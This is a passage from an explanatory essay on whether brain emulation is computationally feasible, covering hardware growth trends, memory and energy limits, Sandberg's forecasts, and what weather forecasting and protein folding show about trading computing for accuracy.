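Errors in T, the time instructions per dollar take to grow tenfold, also matter more at deeper levels, because they scale the whole wait. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this growth would probably continue at a rate of tenfold every 3.5 to 8.7 years. Using those two values instead of 5.6 in their commodity formula moves level 4 to 2029 or 2062 and level 10 to 2128 or 2309. An error in the growth rate can therefore shift the predicted date for a deep level by more than a century, even if the estimate of the computing power it needs is perfect.

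### More money and slower running

A budget k times as large buys k times as much computing, so it brings the date forward by T × log10(k) years. Spending a billion dollars instead of a million brings it forward by 11 years at the supercomputer rate and 19 at the commodity rate. That is enough to reach one more level in most of the table, but not nearly enough to get from level 9 to level 10. Another thousandfold increase, to a trillion dollars, would save the same number of years again.

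Running the simulation slowly brings the date forward, as spending more does. Simulating a brain k times slower than real time needs 1/k of the computing speed, so, as Sandberg notes, a project that accepts this could succeed earlier. At a thousandth of real time, the date again comes forward by 11 or 19 years. An hour of brain activity would then take six weeks to simulate, which may be fast enough to test whether a model thinks but would be impractical for getting work done.

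Izhikevich's 2005 simulation ran 4.2 million times slower than real time. In the formula, accepting that slowdown makes a simulation possible 25 years earlier at the supercomputer rate or 42 years earlier at the commodity rate, but simulating a minute of brain activity would have taken eight years.

Slow running also saves no memory. The computer still has to hold the state of every part, however long it takes to update them.

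### Where the argument succeeds

The computing needed could grow by more than a constant factor per level. Suppose it is doubly exponential in depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, a simulation d levels deeper than today's might need 10^(2^d) times as much computing. If computing grows tenfold every T years, the wait is T × 2^d years. At T = 5, the next level arrives after 10 years, the following ones after 20, 40, 80 and 160, and the tenth after about 5,000. After the first, each level takes as long as all the earlier ones together. Progress in depth is then logarithmic in time, so it continues but soon becomes too slow to matter to anyone planning a project.

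The roadmap's estimates do not follow this pattern, because the factor from one level to the next sometimes falls. The jump to level 10 is very large, but a single large jump is not evidence that each jump is larger than the last.

The sceptic has a stronger case if the cost grows as 2^n, where n is the number of parts. Each added part then doubles the computing required, which means a wait of T × log10(2) years, about 1.1 years at the supercomputer rate and 1.9 at the commodity rate. Progress is still steady, as before, because each step multiplies the requirement by a constant factor, but there are now 10^11 steps, one for each neuron in a human brain, instead of a handful of levels of detail. Adding the neurons one at a time would take more than 10^11 years, at least eight times the age of the universe.

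If the computing a simulation needs is only proportional to its size, the same growth in computing achieves far more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain. If the computing needed is proportional to the number of synapses, going from mouse to human takes 11 or 19 years.

When the cost is exponential, a better method can help more than a faster computer. *Exact Algorithms With Worst-case Guarantee For Scheduling* (2017) points out that if the cost is c^n, a method with a smaller c multiplies the size of the largest solvable problem, whereas faster hardware only adds to it. The paper cites a method whose cost grows as 1.1996^n, which can solve problems about 3.8 times as large as a 2^n method can in the same time. An improvement of that size would not make a brain simulation feasible. For simulations to grow from almost no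 neurons to 10^11 in a century at T = 5, each extra neuron could multiply the cost by no more than about 1.0000000005.

Exponential worst cases can also sometimes be avoided. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) discusses the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Every known method that guarantees the best route has an exponential worst case. Computers have become about a million times faster since the early 1970s, and if each extra city doubled the work, that speed-up would have added about 20 cities to the largest problem anyone could solve. Instead, the record size grew a thousandfold. Trefethen attributes such successes to algorithms that usually run much faster than their worst case, but notes that other exponential problems do seem to be truly hard. So a sceptic who relies on 2^n has to show that the cases relevant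 to brains are hard, not just that the worst case is.

A single level could also require this kind of increase in computation. If each of a brain's 10^26 atoms doubled the computation needed for an exact simulation of quantum states, level 11 would arrive some 10^26 years after level 10.

The argument also succeeds if computing power stops growing, even if the cost of added detail doesn't rise unusually fast. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, warns that Moore's law only extends a past trend and will eventually break down. Levels of detail that need less than the final amount of computing power will still become possible in real time on schedule, but deeper levels never will.

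Suppose a project's budget never buys more than 10^21 FLOP/s. By the roadmap's figures, level 4 would run in real time with plenty of capacity to spare. Level 5 would run ten times slower than real time and level 6 ten thousand times slower, while simulating one second at level 10 would take 3 × 10^14 years. Each level adds a constant number of years to the wait while hardware keeps growing, but multiplies the running time once growth stops. The project can then do little except spend more or find a model that needs less computation.

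Growth in computing only has to slow from a fixed percentage each year to a fixed amount each year for the wait to become exponential. A task that needed a thousand times as much computing would then take roughly a thousand times as long to become feasible.

Sandberg generated 100,000 random scenarios to allow for a limit on growth. Each combined a required level of detail (centred on detailed electrophysiology), a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future price-performance curve that eventually levels off. In 20% of them, computing never became cheap enough. When he fitted the curves to an older set of hardware data, the share rose to 51%. He warned against treating the 20% as a serious bound on the probability of brain emulation, since it reflects guesses about neuroscience as well as trends in hardware.

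He then repeated the exercise with exponential curves that never level off. Such curves eventually reach any finite requirement, yet the median date for the first emulation moved from 2064 (among the scenarios that succeeded) to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole record grows more slowly than hardware had been growing since 2000. A limit on growth therefore determines which levels of detail people can ever afford to simulate, but the forecast date for an affordable level can depend more on how fast computing grows before reaching it.

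The table below compares the cases. In each range of years, the lower figure uses T = 3.7 and the higher uses T = 6.4.

| How cost or computing grows | Wait for the next step | Progress over time | Effect on reaching a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost proportional to the number of neurons | 1.1 to 1.9 years to double the number | Exponential in neurons | Short delay |
| Cost rises as the fourth or fifth power of resolution | 4.5 to 9.6 years to halve the cell width | Exponential in resolution | Delay of decades for very fine grids |
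| Cost multiplies by about 300 at each level | 9 to 16 years for each level | Linear in depth | Delay, longer for deeper levels |
| Cost is doubly exponential in depth | As long as all earlier waits together | Logarithmic in depth | Only the first few levels arrive within centuries |
| Cost doubles with each neuron | 1.1 to 1.9 years for each neuron | Linear in neurons | Out of reach in practice |
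| Computing stops growing | No change up to the limit, then endless | None after the limit | Deeper levels never run in real time |

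## Whether computing keeps growing fast enough

Every waiting time in the previous section depends on how fast computing grows. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom used two growth rates for price-performance, tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity machines. Over the eighteen years since, the slower rate has matched actual hardware much better.

### Computing since 2008

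Published speeds are hard to compare because they are measured on numbers of different lengths, from 64 bits (about 16 decimal digits) in scientific computing to 16 bits (about three digits) or fewer in AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists these speeds for Lux, a new American machine: 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits, 2 × 10^19 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits. Simulating spiking neurons, the roadmap's level 4, needs 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about three times Lux's speed at 64 bits but only a fortieth of its speed at 4 bits.

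Short numbers can also make a neuron model inaccurate. Near a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, the standard 16-bit format can represent voltages only in steps of 0.0625 millivolts. A program that updates the voltage every 0.1 milliseconds would round away any change smaller than half a step, so the voltage of a neuron charging at less than about 0.3 millivolts per millisecond would never change. Programmers can avoid this by keeping the running totals in longer numbers, but they lose some of the speed.

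The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine led the November 2026 list with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). Roadrunner, the leader in June 2008, reached 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is a 2,100-fold increase in a little over 18 years, or tenfold every 5.5 years. At the roadmap's rate for supercomputer speed, tenfold every 3.9 years, the leader would have reached about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than twenty times LineShine's speed.

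The shortfall is larger further down the list. Sandberg and Bostrom also had a formula for the 500th machine, which starts from 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008 and predicts about 4 × 10^17 for late 2026. Only about ten machines in the world are that fast. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the actual 500th machine at 2.857 × 10^15, which means tenfold growth every 7.4 years since 2008. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4% in the six months to November. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 27 years.

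Cost matters more than rank for a project with a fixed budget. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the AI chips sold each quarter in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

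Dividing by 16 gives the speed at 16 bits, assuming that a chip's speed halves when the length of its numbers doubles. On that assumption, one million dollars bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The series doesn't go back to 2019, but Epoch AI has compared individual chips launched before and after that year. One million dollars bought about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, and about 2.4 × 10^16 with its A100, launched in 2020. The table compares these figures with the roadmap's formulas.

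| What $1 million buys, in FLOP/s | 2019 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, commodity computers (64-bit) | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Roadmap, supercomputers (64-bit) | 9.6 × 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| AI chips at peak speed (16-bit) | 2.4 × 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^16 |

The supercomputer formula was too optimistic by a factor of eight or nine, even if 16-bit operations count in full. The commodity formula looks far too pessimistic until the precision is made equal. Lux is about 32 times slower at 64 bits than it should be at 16, judging from its 8-bit speed. If other AI chips had the same ratio, a million dollars would have bought about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 64 bits, very close to the commodity forecast. (The roadmap's dollars are those of 2007, but inflation changes these comparisons by less than a factor of two.)

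Epoch AI's prices cover the chip alone, and its speeds are the maximum on the specification sheet. When Epoch AI added each chip's share of the server's price, the leading chips' speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 30% a year, or tenfold every 8.8 years.

Much of the progress also comes from features that a brain simulation may be unable to use. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware grew by 36% a year, but according to Epoch AI, the raw number of operations per second grew by only about 20%. Further gains came from shorter numbers and from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Tensor cores suit the dense grids of numbers in AI models better than the sparse wiring of a brain. A simulation that gained nothing from either would have to rely on the 20% annual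 growth, and at that rate chips take almost 13 years to become ten times faster.

If the computing power a dollar buys grows 49% a year, a million dollars would buy the 10^22 FLOP/s needed for level 5, detailed electrophysiology, in about 2055, with a confidence interval of 2049 to 2064. The FLOP/s figure refers to peak speed at 16-bit precision. The roadmap's dates for the same budget, once corrected, were 2041 and 2068.

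### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Computing for AI has grown much faster, mostly because of higher spending. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, purchases of AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending grew 16-fold while price-performance grew 2.5-fold, and together they multiplied the computing sold per quarter by 40. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the increase.

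Spending can't keep growing like that for long, because another 16-fold rise would bring it to nearly $4 trillion a year. Once budgets level off, total computing can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. A neuroscience project with a constant budget already has this limit.

Growth in computing capacity also depends on using more power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that computing capacity at 8 bits grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the installed chips improve at the rate given in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, capacity can grow that fast only if power consumption rises by about 86% a year. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale at the top of the TOP500, where LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but draws 42% more power. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026)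 gives LineShine's efficiency as 52 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt at 64 bits, compared with 61 × 10^9 for El Capitan.

The AI boom may be making scientific computing harder to buy. Only 27 machines were new to the November list, the fewest since it began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies' demand has made memory and other components scarce. But those companies own very large machines. ITPro cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI sites have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the two sites together have a peak of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a fifth of what level 5 needs. All the sites in Epoch AI's count, equivalent to 15.8 million H100s, would together just exceed level 5's requirement.

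### Memory and communication

Peak speed matters only if processors have data to work on. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which processors can exchange data, now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. Forecasters had expected the opposite. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that $1 million would buy enough memory for level 4 by 2019, but that commodity computers at that price would not be fast enough until 2042. Their estimate for supercomputers was that they would be fast enough in 2019 too, or in 2026 once the estimate is corrected. Sandberg later left memory out of his model because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power was.

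Speed and memory have diverged, as Lux shows. Its 8-bit speed is 20 times the roadmap's figure for level 4, but its graphics processors (GPUs) have 1,100 terabytes of memory, about a seventh of the 8,000 that level 4 needs.

Spiking models do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its list of several thousand targets, fetches the strength of each synapse from memory and adds it to the target's input, which is roughly one addition per synapse. The targets are scattered through memory, so the processor can't read them efficiently as one block, and many are handled by other processors, which have to be sent a message. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) identifies this combination of light computation, irregular memory access and unstructured communication as a major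 bottleneck. GPUs keep memory closer to their processors than CPUs do, but have the same problem.

A second supercomputer benchmark, HPCG, tests this kind of work more directly because its equations involve scattered data. LineShine runs it at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its speed on the main benchmark. Feng and colleagues sustained almost the same speed, 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, when they simulated a human-sized brain on LineShine.

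Older simulations had the same problem. The 2025 report describes a simulation of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K computer, which could perform 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The roadmap allows 10^4 operations per synapse per second at level 4, or 5.4 × 10^16 per second for this model, so arithmetic alone should have made it about five times slower than real time, but it ran 578 times slower. A later simulation by Lu and colleagues, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, which gave the simulation less than five bytes per synapse.

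Adding processors reduces the arithmetic each one does but increases the number of signals that cross between them. A simulated neuron can't advance until its incoming signals arrive, so the slowest messages limit the speed of the whole simulation. In the 2006 Blue Gene simulation of 22 million neurons, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 the overhead had reached 23%. Setting up the network can also be slow. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes an earlier method that built the connections in ordinary memory and then copied them to the GPU, and a faster one that builds them directly on the GPU.

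One way around the shortage of memory is to generate connections afresh whenever the program needs them, which let Izhikevich fit 10^15 synapses onto 27 processors in 2005. That works for random wiring that a formula can reproduce, but an emulation has to store the wiring of an actual brain. Another option is to put memory on the same chip as the processor. According to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations*, this makes delays orders of magnitude shorter than with external memory. Sandberg and Bostrom had already suggested that emulations might need many small processors with their own memory, after finding that memory access times improved tenfold only every 18.9 years, much more slowly than capacity per dollar.

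If brain simulations keep using only 1% of a machine's peak speed, they will need machines a hundred times faster than they would at full use. At Epoch AI's rate, that adds about 11.5 years to the wait. If processors keep improving faster than memory, the usable share of peak speed will fall and the delay will grow. More detailed models should keep processors busier, though. The roadmap's level 4 performs about one operation per stored byte at each step, while level 5 performs about a hundred.

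### Physical limits

Physics also limits how far computing can improve. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary processors erase bits constantly, because they overwrite old results with new ones.

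Rahman gives the H100's efficiency as up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. If each operation erases 16 bits, Landauer's limit is 4.6 × 10^-20 joules per operation, about 15 million times less. If efficiency grew by 40% a year, it would reach Landauer's limit in roughly 50 years. The table shows what both energy figures imply for simulating a human brain in real time.

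| Level | FLOP/s | Power at the H100's efficiency | Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.7 megawatts | 0.05 watts |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 7 gigawatts | 460 watts |
| 7. Proteins | 10^26 | 7 × 10^13 watts | 4.6 megawatts |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 7 × 10^17 watts | 46 gigawatts |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 7 × 10^30 watts | 4.6 × 10^23 watts |

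Landauer's bound is no obstacle up to level 7, where the minimum power is about a ninth of what LineShine draws today. Level 9 would need more than a thousand times LineShine's power. Level 10 would need about a thousandth of the Sun's output, and running the simulation slowly would not reduce the total energy, since the bound applies to each operation however long it takes. Simulating a single second would use as much energy as the world now uses in several centuries. This rules out the previous section's plan of waiting 86 years and then spending two simulating that second, unless the computer avoids erasing bits.

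Reversible computers could in principle avoid Landauer's bound, because they keep enough information to undo each step. But when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, the best reversible circuits still released a hundred times more energy than the theoretical minimum. Sandberg notes that cooling a computer from 300 kelvin to 3 lowers the bound only a hundredfold, and that the cooling itself takes energy. Even an ideal refrigerator would use about 99 joules to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the gain.

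Speed is a far less serious obstacle to level 10 than heat. Sandberg cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, level 10 would need a computer weighing at least a tonne.

### A forecast in which growth stops

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model combines uncertainty about hardware, scanning and neuroscience. In each scenario, the first emulation arrives once there is affordable computing, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

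Sandberg centered the level of detail on electrophysiology, with a variance of one level, and made every order of magnitude in his range of budgets equally likely. He generated the growth curves by resampling historical price-performance data and fitting an S-shaped curve to each sample. In his model, serious research on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about ten more, give or take ten. The time needed for the neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years.

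In the scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The older dataset, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, gave a slightly earlier median, 2059, but raised the share of scenarios in which hardware never suffices from 20% to 51%.

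The data barely constrain where the S-curve flattens, because its early part looks much like an exponential. Sandberg's median for 2100 is 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar, but the 90% interval runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46. The upper end is physically impossible at any realistic price. A dollar would buy 3 × 10^52 instructions per second, while one of the limits Sandberg cites allows a kilogram of matter to process only about 10^50 bits per second. The 20% and the 51% therefore reflect the choice of dataset and curve more than knowledge of when progress will end.

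One of Sandberg's conclusions also has a problem with units. He writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, "roughly proteome level simulations". But 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second, ten million times the 10^26 FLOP/s that the roadmap gives for proteins and a thousand times its figure for level 9. The threshold would be close to the protein level if he meant 10^27 operations per second, but above every level up to 9 if he meant MIPS. His description fits operations per second better. However, a $1 million budget at the median price for 2100 buys 7.7 × 10^26 MIPS, which is close to the threshold as written.

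The economist Robin Hanson objected to the flattening when he wrote about the earlier version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that physics limits computers and that costs may fall more slowly in future. But he found it very implausible that costs would soon stop falling forever while artificial computing was still far more expensive than biological brains, which seem far from optimised. In the model, this happens by about 2040. He also criticised the assumption that a project's budget never grows, as if economic growth had stopped too. A reader commented that using a protein may always be cheaper than computing what it does. That is plausible for the deepest levels, but, as the reader added, it doesn't rule out machines that do equivalent work in some other way.

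Landauer's bound supports Hanson's view for the shallower levels. A computer operating at the bound could run a level 5 simulation on 460 watts, so if the cost of that simulation stops falling long before computers reach the bound, the reason will be economic or technical. For molecular simulation, however, physics does impose something like the floor he rejected.

Sandberg responded to the problem in an appendix to version 1.2 with the exponential fit described in the previous section. The fit removes the floor but moves the median to 2115, with half of the dates between 2101 and 2129. He considered joining several exponentials with different rates, but thought this too arbitrary, because a forecaster could produce almost any future growth by placing a bend near the end of the data.

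Hanson also points out that budgets grow, but this would make little difference this century. If a project's budget grew with the economy at 3% a year, it would take 78 years to grow tenfold. Budget growth would matter over longer periods. A simulation that was still a thousand times too expensive when prices stopped falling would become affordable after about 230 years, whereas with a fixed budget it never would.

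## What weather forecasting and protein folding show about buying accuracy with computing

The waiting times so far are for a brain simulation that needs a fixed amount of computing to run in real time. Most people who run simulations can choose how much computing to use, and more of it gives a somewhat better answer. Weather forecasters have faced this choice since the 1950s. Like people who simulate brains, they divide a physical system into small parts and step it forward in time.

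### What ten times more computing bought

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. They measured performance in chess and Go by Elo ratings, which rank players. For weather, they used the average error in the daily maximum and minimum temperatures forecast by NOAA, the US weather agency. For protein folding, they used a score out of 100 for how closely a predicted structure matches the measured one, and for oil exploration, the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing power.

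| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times more computing | Variation explained by the straight line | Variation explained by a power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 80% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 63% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 92% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30 °F less error | 73% | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 88% |
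| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 78% |

Thompson and his co-authors conclude that computing explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, and that linear gains needed exponentially more of it. In chess, this is because each additional move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must check. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10^4 positions, and looking six ahead means 10^6.

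In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the three-day error by about 0.33 degrees, so a one-degree improvement takes about 1,000 times as much computing. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year, or tenfold every 5.6 years. At that rate, the error should have fallen by about 0.06 degrees a year, or 2.7 degrees over the 45 years from 1972 to 2017. It actually fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0. Exponential growth in computing thus went with linear progress in accuracy, as it would for a brain simulation whose computing needs multiply with each level of detail.

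The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They measure how closely the points follow the line, and two quantities that both rise for decades will fit a line closely even if neither affects the other. In the MIT News interview *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation*, Thompson replies that weather agencies check that a longer run improves the forecast before they buy a faster machine, and that performance jumps when they install one. The paper tested for such jumps by comparing changes in computing with changes in performance, and the results were mixed. For weather, the link was significant only in the three-day forecasts. In chess, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing fell from 242 points to 93 and was no longer significant. Thompson and his co-authors point out that designers may need time to make use of new hardware. But satellites and other instruments improved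 over the same decades, and a line with computing as its only variable includes their contribution in the effect of computing.

We also can't tell from the data whether the required computing grows exponentially. A power law, in which the three-day error shrinks as computing to the power −0.0355, fits about as well. (The last two columns of the table are not strictly comparable, because the power law is fitted to the logarithm of performance.) Under the power law, the computing needed grows as the 28th power of accuracy. This growth is polynomial, but halving the error would still take about 300 million times as much computing. The two fits diverge only far beyond the data. With a further billionfold increase in computing, the straight line predicts a three-day error close to zero, which no real forecast could achieve, while the power law predicts about 1.4 degrees.

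### Why an extra day of forecast costs so much

Finer grids account for part of the computing that forecasts need. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced the width of its grid cells from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computing, so this refinement takes about 13,000 times as much. If the time steps also have to shrink in proportion, as in the earlier rule for three-dimensional grids, the factor is about 300,000. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting states to see how far the results spread. This set of runs, called an ensemble, can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100.

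A finer grid reduces the model's own errors, but it cannot correct errors in the starting data. By the earlier formula for chaotic systems, in which errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, a starting error ε reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after

t = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

If forecast errors double every two days, halving the starting error adds two days to the useful forecast. Each extra day therefore requires starting data about 1.4 times as accurate. Ten extra days require data 32 times as accurate, and twenty require data about a thousand times as accurate.

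The atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this formula implies, because its smallest disturbances grow fastest and then spread to larger scales. Each halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total gain would never exceed four days, however much computing power was available. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this effect in 1969, and it underlies the common view that detailed forecasts cannot reach much beyond two weeks.

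*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week limit. It adjusted the starting data and produced skilful hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) to at least 33 days. But the adjustments were chosen to reduce the forecast error, which requires knowing how the weather turned out. Small errors also tend not to grow quickly at first in machine-learned weather models, so the result may reflect the model more than the atmosphere.

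Thompson and colleagues' fits suggest that, at NOAA's 2017 level of computing, making a four-day forecast as accurate as the three-day one would take about 15 times as much computing. Making the five-, six- or seven-day forecast as accurate as the one a day shorter would take between about 30 and 60 times as much.

### AlphaFold and learned weather models

A learned surrogate is a model trained to predict the output of a detailed simulation using a fraction of the computing. The best-known examples come from weather forecasting and protein folding, the two fields where it is hardest to get enough computing for detailed simulation.

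A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A moderate-sized one might have 10^300 possible configurations, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so no computer could check them all. Simulating the motion of the atoms avoids that search but requires femtosecond time steps. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, instead predicts the folded shape from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Its developers trained it on structures that biologists had already measured. The second version reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, the competition that supplied Thompson and colleagues' protein data. The trained network needs only minutes on a single GPU for a protein of ordinary length.

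AlphaFold's success still took a lot of computing, apparently most of it for training. Thompson and colleagues include both versions of AlphaFold in their protein data, where computing rose about 29,000-fold in six years. However, they could extract computing figures for only five systems from the around 200 papers they reviewed, and their figure for the first AlphaFold is an estimate based on another program.

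They also report that the team behind Rosetta@home, an older folding project, gained only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 from each tenfold increase in computing when it kept the same method. These figures come from the paper's table. (The text gives 3% to 8%, apparently ten times too much.) The 6.7 points in the main analysis therefore seem to come largely from better methods that could make use of more computing.

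Learned weather models involve a similar tradeoff. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical model as a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. The training data cover about 40 years. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting state. A physics-based model has to cover the same 6 to 24 hours in many short steps, solving equations at each one.

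The savings are large, although estimates vary. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) gives a speed-up of as much as 10^4 to 10^5 once training is complete. NOAA's own figure is lower. *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* (Jacobs) reports that a 16-day forecast uses 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based model and finishes in about 40 minutes. The physics-based global models take about two and a half hours, according to a NOAA official in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), and can occupy tens of thousands of processors. Using 0.3% of the computing is a saving of about 330-fold, not counting training. Hardware progress would take almost 15 years to match that at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold every 5.8 years.

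These models are often more accurate as well. ECMWF began running one, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that it outperformed the physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs) reports a preliminary comparison of 13 storms in 2025. DeepMind's average error in a hurricane's position five days ahead was 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main American model. The comparison did not include ECMWF's model, which has long been stronger than the American one. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that a DeepMind paper of August 2026 found a gain of about one day, making three-day forecasts as good as earlier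 two-day ones. NOAA would have had to multiply its computing many times over to improve its temperature forecasts by that much.

### Better forecasts from less detail

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for this accuracy that bears on how much detail a simulation needs. They used a standard toy model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables for large-scale circulation and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained 12 neural networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. But it predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than a network trained on only those variables, at intervals ten times as long.

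They found a similar trade-off among versions of the Pangu-Weather model. The version with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with a 1-hour step gave them for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, so its mistakes also have more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small-scale processes without their fast error growth. They add that an old estimate put the data needed for forecasting from past weather at 10^30 years. That estimate was for a method that looks for a past state closely matching the present one, whereas a network can learn rules that apply to states it has never seen.

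Learned weather models can forecast accurately even when they get the underlying physical processes wrong. Chen and colleagues examined four learned ensembles over five days in June 2021. Three had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. The fourth, which combines learned parts with physical equations, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales.

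Simpler models had an advantage long before machine learning. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how an American team produced the first computer forecast in 1950, using a model in which air density depends only on pressure. The machine took 24 hours to forecast 24 hours of weather. The US had routine computer forecasts by 1955. Britain's Met Office preferred a more detailed model that included temperature, but it had to borrow computers and made little progress between 1956 and 1959. The Americans were partly lucky, because the simple model suited weather over the eastern United States better than over Britain.

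### Where learned models can fail

A surrogate may fail in conditions unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that three learned weather models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much, and that the errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was partly due to the test. Each model gave a single forecast, and training had pushed it towards the average of the plausible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if the test covers only days that turned out to be extreme.

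Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four learned ensembles, which give a range of outcomes, on heat, cold and wind records set in 2022. The learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every forecast length and margin over the old record, but their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same advantage for record heat in every region they considered, and weather-station measurements confirmed it.

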